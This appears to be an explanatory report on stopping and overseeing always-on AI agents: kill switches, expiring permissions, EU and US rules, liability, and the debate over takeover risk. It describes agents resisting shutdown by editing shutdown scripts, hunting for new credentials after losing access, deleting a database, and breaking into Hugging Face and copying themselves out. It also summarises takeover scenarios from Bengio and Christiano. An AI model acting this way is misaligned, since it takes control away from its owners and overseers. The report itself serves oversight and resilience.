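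If an agent reports only problems, its owner can't tell from its silence whether all is well or it has crashed. A separate program can check for a short signal after each scheduled run and alert the owner if none arrives.

### What it takes to stop an agent

Summer Yue told her OpenClaw agent to stop deleting her email, but her messages did not interrupt it, and she had to run to the computer. A stop command in the chat is only more text for the model to read, so a dependable stop has to work whether or not the model reads it.

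If the design studio's invoice agent starts paying suppliers twice at 2 a.m., someone or something first has to notice. The payment service could raise an alarm at the second payment with the same invoice number, well before the owner wakes up.

Someone also needs the authority to act on an alert. At OpenAI, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym runs three weeks before the company understood what was happening, but the on-call staff advised against stopping the runs. An organisation can reduce this hesitation by deciding in advance who may stop an agent without asking anyone else.

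At night, it often makes sense to let software pause the agent. Suppose that pausing the invoice agent until morning costs the studio $50 in delays, while letting a real fault continue could cost $1,500. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 30 is real. Pausing an agent that keeps a busy online shop running might cost thousands of dollars, so pausing it would require stronger evidence of a fault.

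The off switch has to be outside the agent's reach. If it is a script on the same machine, an agent with full access can edit it, as some models did in shutdown tests. A hosted service can put the switch in the software that starts each run. Someone running an agent at home could stop it from a separate administrator account or by unplugging the machine.

To stop an always-on agent, the owner should first pause its event inbox and all timers so that the next email or timer doesn't start another run. The owner should then end the current run and everything it started, including other agents, rented servers and any scripts that may still be running in the background.

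Next, the owner has to withdraw the agent's credentials. It is better to end the run first, because an agent that suddenly loses its credentials may look for others, as the one at PocketOS did. The exception is when money or data is disappearing and the owner can withdraw the credentials faster than they can end the run. Some services keep existing sessions open for a while after the owner cancels a login, so the owner may need to close those separately.

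Finally, somebody has to leave the work in a safe state. The studio would compare the bank's list of payments with its accounts, because the agent may have paid a bill without recording it. New events can collect in the inbox in the meantime. Before restarting the agent, the owner should remove whatever caused the trouble, such as an email or a note in the agent's memory, because otherwise the first run may repeat the mistake.

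*How should boards respond when their AI has a 'heartbeat'* (2026), the consultancy EY's advice to company directors, recommends a kill switch, ways to undo changes, detailed logs and a rehearsed incident plan. Companies are probably most likely to skip the rehearsal. A useful drill lasts longer than the longest interval the agent commonly waits between runs. If a forgotten job wakes the agent every hour, a ten-minute drill may end before anyone discovers that the kill switch didn't work.

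### Permissions that lapse unless a person renews them

A permission that expires can stop an agent without an alarm, unlike every stop described so far. For example, the owner might let the agent pay suppliers until 10 a.m. on Friday. If nobody renews the permission by then, the payment service refuses further payments.

The short-lived keys discussed earlier usually renew automatically, so they limit the damage from a stolen key but not from a forgotten agent. A time-limited permission expires unless a person confirms that the agent still has a purpose. If an employee leaves halfway through a 30-day permission, their agent loses access 15 days later, even if nobody remembers it exists.

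If a company has 100 agents and renewing each one's access takes a minute a week, its staff will spend about 87 hours a year on renewals. They may also start renewing everything without checking. The company could save most of that time by renewing read-only access every three months and keeping weekly renewal for agents that can spend money or delete data.

Permissions should expire during working hours, when someone can deal with the consequences. Once they do, the agent needs a harmless way to continue, such as preparing drafts, and it must not be able to renew the permissions itself. EY likewise recommends time-limited access and says agents should not be able to give themselves extra permissions.

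OpenAI is developing a broader version for its own systems. EconoTimes reports that each category of work would need a valid safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe. The safety case would also specify how the work must be monitored. OpenAI's systems would automatically stop work that lacked a valid case or did not meet the case's requirements. OpenAI has given no date for this.

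### Microsoft's draft code

Agents would be easier for their owners to stop if the models cooperated. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on September 14, 2026. According to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), the draft forbids models to resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. Models must stay within the bounds their operators set and may not expand their goals. Any agent a model delegates work to must follow safety limits at least as strict and obey instructions to shut down.

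Under the draft, a model should fail a task rather than break or work around a rule to finish it. Several of the accidents described above began when an agent worked around an obstacle. A model that reliably stopped at obstacles would have left the PocketOS task unfinished but the company's database intact.

Microsoft had not yet used the code in training when it published the draft. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company planned to revise the code towards the end of the year, after a public consultation, and to use it for models from 2027.

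### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Common identity standards could help an owner find and withdraw an agent's access across many services at once. But NIST is not a regulator, and the initiative puts no legal duty on anyone who runs an agent.

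Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before deploying it, make particular people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell its users what it can do. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much. The framework is voluntary, but organisations in Singapore remain responsible under existing law for what their agents do.

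### Binding duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used to select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. An agent that files a design studio's invoices would normally fall outside this category. If the studio also had it rank job applicants, the requirement could apply to that work.

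The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not generally require a person to approve every action, so it can allow unattended work if someone can monitor and stop the system.

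These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Since August 2, 2026, however, providers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty can cover an agent that answers strangers' emails at night.

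### Who pays for the damage

No major legal system treats an AI agent as a person who can owe money. Responsibility falls on the people and companies behind it, usually starting with whoever deployed it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim about a chatbot, so it does not settle how courts elsewhere will treat agents.

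Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing must still prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. An agent's contracts can also bind an absent owner. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions.

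An owner may recover some of the loss from the agent's supplier, depending on the contract, but software contracts often cap the supplier's liability. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software including AI, apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules cover the destruction of personal data but not data used for professional purposes, so a business in PocketOS's position could not claim under them for its lost bookings.

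When a claim depends on whether an owner took reasonable care, a judge may still compare the owner's precautions with published guidance such as Singapore's. An owner who gave an agent unlimited access, kept no logs and had no way to stop it would have a weak defence, and being asleep when the harm occurred would do little to excuse them.

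## How serious the danger is: the arguments on each side

People who disagree about how dangerous always-on agents are mostly agree on which incidents have happened. Some see the PocketOS deletion and the break-in at Hugging Face as early signs of systems that people will fail to control. Others see them as failures by companies that left powerful access keys unsecured and did not monitor their own networks. The first group is often thinking of a takeover by AI, and the second of a lost database or a $50,000 bill.

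### Handing over control by degrees

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk increases as people give an agent more control. They wrote the paper at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later.

Mitchell and colleagues sort systems into five levels of autonomy. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between set paths. At the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stay below full autonomy, which they define as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints".

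These levels do not depend on whether anyone is watching. The design studio's invoice agent works alone at night but is on the fourth level because it has a fixed set of tools. An OpenClaw agent with an unrestricted command line is on the fifth even while its owner watches. The conclusion would therefore rule out some always-on agents and allow many others.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" bases its case mainly on the limits of guardrails, which cover only what people foresaw, while an agent that writes its own code can do things nobody planned for. The paper cites a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. It accepts that some benefits grow with autonomy, but finds no clear benefit in making agents fully autonomous.

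That last claim is harder to defend now, because agents do much of their most useful work by writing and running code. The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is one example, although a proof checker constrained the result. The argument also rests on an analysis of values rather than measurements, so an owner cannot use it to work out how much risk each level adds.

Some jobs leave an AI agent no time to consult a person. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) gives the example of a driverless taxi that has to avoid a collision. Office work is seldom so urgent, and a supplier's invoice can usually wait until staff arrive in the morning.

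### Bengio's case against agents

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to building any very capable AI that pursues goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that almost any goal gives an agent reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards, and to gain more control over its surroundings. An agent too weak to resist people would do best to behave well until it was strong enough to resist. It could also run as many copies of itself as it had computers for.

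Bengio and colleagues do not claim to know how likely this is. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should avoid experiments that might cause a catastrophe when nobody can estimate the odds. The shutdown and copying tests described earlier are weak evidence either way, because the argument concerns far more capable agents.

Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called a "Scientist AI", trained to explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, with no goals of its own. It could check each action an agent proposed and block those too likely to cause harm. This resembles today's automatic review, which uses ordinary language models. The Scientist AI is a research plan, so it has no miss rate to compare with those of current reviewers. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a bad actor could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next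 and reporting back the results.

They also suggest simpler measures, such as limiting what an agent can do and how far ahead it can plan. Narrow permissions limit what it can do. Limiting how far ahead it can plan is harder for an always-on agent, because its standing goals and notes may last for months.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They expect an agent that takes instructions too literally, or lacks common sense, to fail at small jobs long before anyone trusts it with large ones.

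Small jobs do not always reveal an agent's faults, though. Summer Yue's agent worked well on a test inbox for weeks before it deleted her real email, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But OpenAI locked away the main model's weights afterwards, roughly the response Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). By "takeover" he means a world in which AI systems make the important decisions and no person, including the US president, can stop them.

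*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano called this "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. These figures are consistent, since an even chance over three years is about 21% a year if the risk is constant.

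*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how Christiano thinks AI could take over. In his scenario, AI begins to improve itself quickly inside a leading AI company. A group of the company's agents gains control of its systems and copies itself out, much as happened at Hugging Face but on a far larger scale. Billions of very capable copies take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the government. Christiano adds that slowing down would be hard because the companies' security is weak, so a rival could steal the model and carry on.

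This scenario starts with agents that work inside AI companies and have access to research code and large amounts of computing power, not with an invoice agent. It can happen more easily if a company does not watch its agents or limit their credentials, and ordinary owners make the same mistakes.

Christiano's numbers are an expert's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such estimates rest on neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, and that forecasters often differ by orders of magnitude. Their objection is a good reason not to treat his roughly even odds as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is small.

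The one-year risk depends heavily on whether AI can soon take over AI research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced in its tests. But METR recently saw progress in designing evaluations, which suggests this obstacle may not last long.

### When many copies fail together

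Suppose 100,000 businesses each have an agent with a one in 10,000 chance of wiping its owner's records on any given day. On average, ten businesses a day lose their records. If the failures are independent, more than 25 businesses lose their records on the same day about once in 150 years.

If every failure instead came from a fault shared by all the agents, the average would still be ten a day, but all 100,000 businesses would lose their records on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. Specialists who can restore 100 businesses a day could easily keep up with ten failures a day, but they would need 1,000 days to recover from a shared failure. A good record would also be weak evidence of safety, because there is a 90% chance that the first three years would pass without any failure.

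Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Many owners rely on the same few models, and an agent's reviewer may share its blind spots if both run on similar models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Windows. They concede that an agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss if it misbehaved. They propose preventing any one company from having that much control.

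Similar agents can behave differently in the same situation. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. Providers can also release updates in stages. If only 1% of the businesses received a faulty update on the first day, at most 1,000 would lose their records before the provider could withdraw it. A staged release would not help with a fault that appears only at the end of the month, when every agent does the accounts.

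### Speed and dependence

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, but agents don't always act too fast for people to stop them. OpenAI had weeks of warning in the case of the Hugging Face attack. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, a report from a security conference, denies that the attack happened at lightning speed and blames people for failing to control the agents.

This is only partly reassuring, because extra time does not help if no one is watching the agent. In April and June 2025, researchers ran exercises that simulated a loss of control at an AI company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Daniel Alabi, an engineer quoted in Ramesh's *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026), says that a check at the start of a long task is not enough, because the agent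 may gain new abilities as it works and each one should prompt a new assessment.

An agent is harder to switch off when an organisation depends on it. PocketOS's customers could get by without their database for a weekend. But suppose a hospital's agents process 2,000 drug orders a day and the remaining staff can handle only 500. Each day without the agents would leave 1,500 orders unprocessed, so managers might keep a faulty agent running because stopping it seemed worse. The patients would not have chosen that risk, and the Cloud Security Alliance makes the same point about suppliers, business partners and strangers whom an organisation's agents may harm.

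Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to punish companies that hand over control carelessly. Their example is Uber's self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture and which Uber later had to sell. They admit that market pressure worked much less well for social media, where it is hard to trace harm to a particular product. Market pressure should therefore work better against an agent that deletes a database, where everyone can see what happened, than against one that slowly corrupts a company's records.

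### Ordinary faults and known remedies

Any system administrator would have recognized the causes of the PocketOS accident, such as a key that granted too much access. After the Hugging Face attack, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* that agents are not inherently uncontrollable, and recommended access limits, monitoring and logs. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* notes that most of the agents' attempts failed and that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

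Bills and quotas also limit how much an agent can consume. A provider's hard quota can stop a runaway agent long before it noticeably affects the world's supply of computing power. The important exceptions are agents whose accounts top up automatically and agents that use stolen accounts.

People delete databases too. TV4 blamed human error for the loss of its reality show, after others had blamed an agent. But an agent with the same error rate as a person can still cause accidents more often, because it does more tasks. If both make a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a person who does ten tasks a day makes one about every three years, while an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day makes one every ten days. The agent also gets 100 times as much done, so the harm per task is the same, but the people who repair the damage will have much more work.

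Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so their argument does not depend on agents being weak. They recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence. For an always-on agent, this means separate backups, narrow permissions and a way to continue the work by hand. These measures work whether the agent misunderstood its task, followed an attacker's instructions or was trying to avoid shutdown.

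In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that bans would delay the danger only briefly, noting that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. But they acknowledge that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government has done little to help. They make a good case that society could manage the risk, but they do not claim that it is doing so yet.

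The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the Hugging Face attack to the Morris worm of 1988. The worm was a program that a graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made it spread to about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the network. It led to the first national team for responding to computer emergencies, which began with four part-time workers, but a wider network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. The essay warns that defenders will not have that much time with agents, especially once attackers deploy groups of them on purpose.

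### What unattended work is worth

Companies that sell always-on agents argue that useful work often comes up when nobody is working, for example when a server fails at night. Unattended software can also protect systems. Google added language models to the tools that automatically test open-source software for security flaws, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that the tools now find problems more effectively.

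An operator can weigh the value of such work against the risk. Imagine an online shop that loses $50 for every minute it is down and has 12 outages a year at night. A person takes 40 minutes to wake up and fix each one, while an agent takes two, so the agent saves the shop $22,800 a year. If the agent could also cause an accident costing $1 million, it is worth having only if the chance of that accident is below about 2.3% a year. If tighter permissions cap the loss at $100,000, the shop can accept a chance of almost 23%.

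### 45 minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012, trading software without AI caused the kind of damage people now fear from agents. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, explains how it happened.

In late July, the stockbroker Knight Capital was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when customers' orders arrived on August 1, the missed server started Power Peg.

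Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had traded enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop new orders. Knight ended up with $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At the average rate of buildup, they would have passed the $2 million limit in less than a second.

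The Knight case supports both the worry about speed and the view that the remedies are ordinary. Software that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones could have caught the fault, and an automatic limit on the total could have contained it. But a rule already required brokers to have such controls, and Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under it (SEC, 2013). If a regulated financial company did not install the known safeguards, many owners of agents probably won't either.

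Knight's trading software is a good comparison for an agent stuck in a runaway loop, but a poor one for an agent that works around obstacles. It could only send orders, and once Knight stopped it, it could not look for another password to keep going. Counting its orders would have revealed the fault, but counting can't show whether an agent has misunderstood an instruction such as "keep the mailbox tidy". The losses were also mostly financial, although 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

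### What would change people's minds

Existing incident lists cannot show how often agents fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, which are a biased selection. A register of the model version, time and cause of each failure would provide better evidence. If unrelated owners had accidents in the days after the same update, people who consider the risk ordinary should become more worried. Researchers could also give thousands of agents on different models the same expired password and count how many took the same harmful step. It would be reassuring if the agents responded in many different ways.

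The sides also disagree about whether people will be able to undo the damage. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, and Hugging Face contained the attack. A copy of an agent that survived a determined effort to remove it, or an accident that destroyed both data and backups at many companies, would be strong evidence that such successes cannot continue. Worry about lasting disruption should ease if defenders consistently remove the newest agents from realistic networks in repeated tests, and companies consistently restore their data in unannounced drills.

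Bengio and colleagues expect the danger to grow as AI companies use more computing power, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect better AI to help defenders too. One useful test is how quickly organisations detect their own agents' misconduct, which took from days to months in the 2026 incidents. If detection times fall to minutes as models improve, safeguards are probably keeping up. Another test is how quickly the weakest organisations fix known flaws. If attackers can get a new hacking ability from an open-weight model after six months and a hospital needs nine months to prepare, the hospital is exposed for three months.

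The last disagreement is over whether having a person in the loop makes an agent safer. People caught the error in the missile alarm that Mitchell and colleagues describe, which suggests that it can, but Anthropic's paid testers let most dangerous commands through. Those people had separate warning systems to compare, while the testers were judging one request among dozens. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the Toronto audience that supervising a much more intelligent system would be like a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

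A fairer test would randomly assign real owners to approve actions themselves, rely on automatic review or use both, and compare the damage over several months. If owners caught dangerous actions that automatic review missed, that would be a good reason to keep them involved even though they slow the work down. If they caught almost nothing extra, they would do better to spend their time setting permissions and testing backups.
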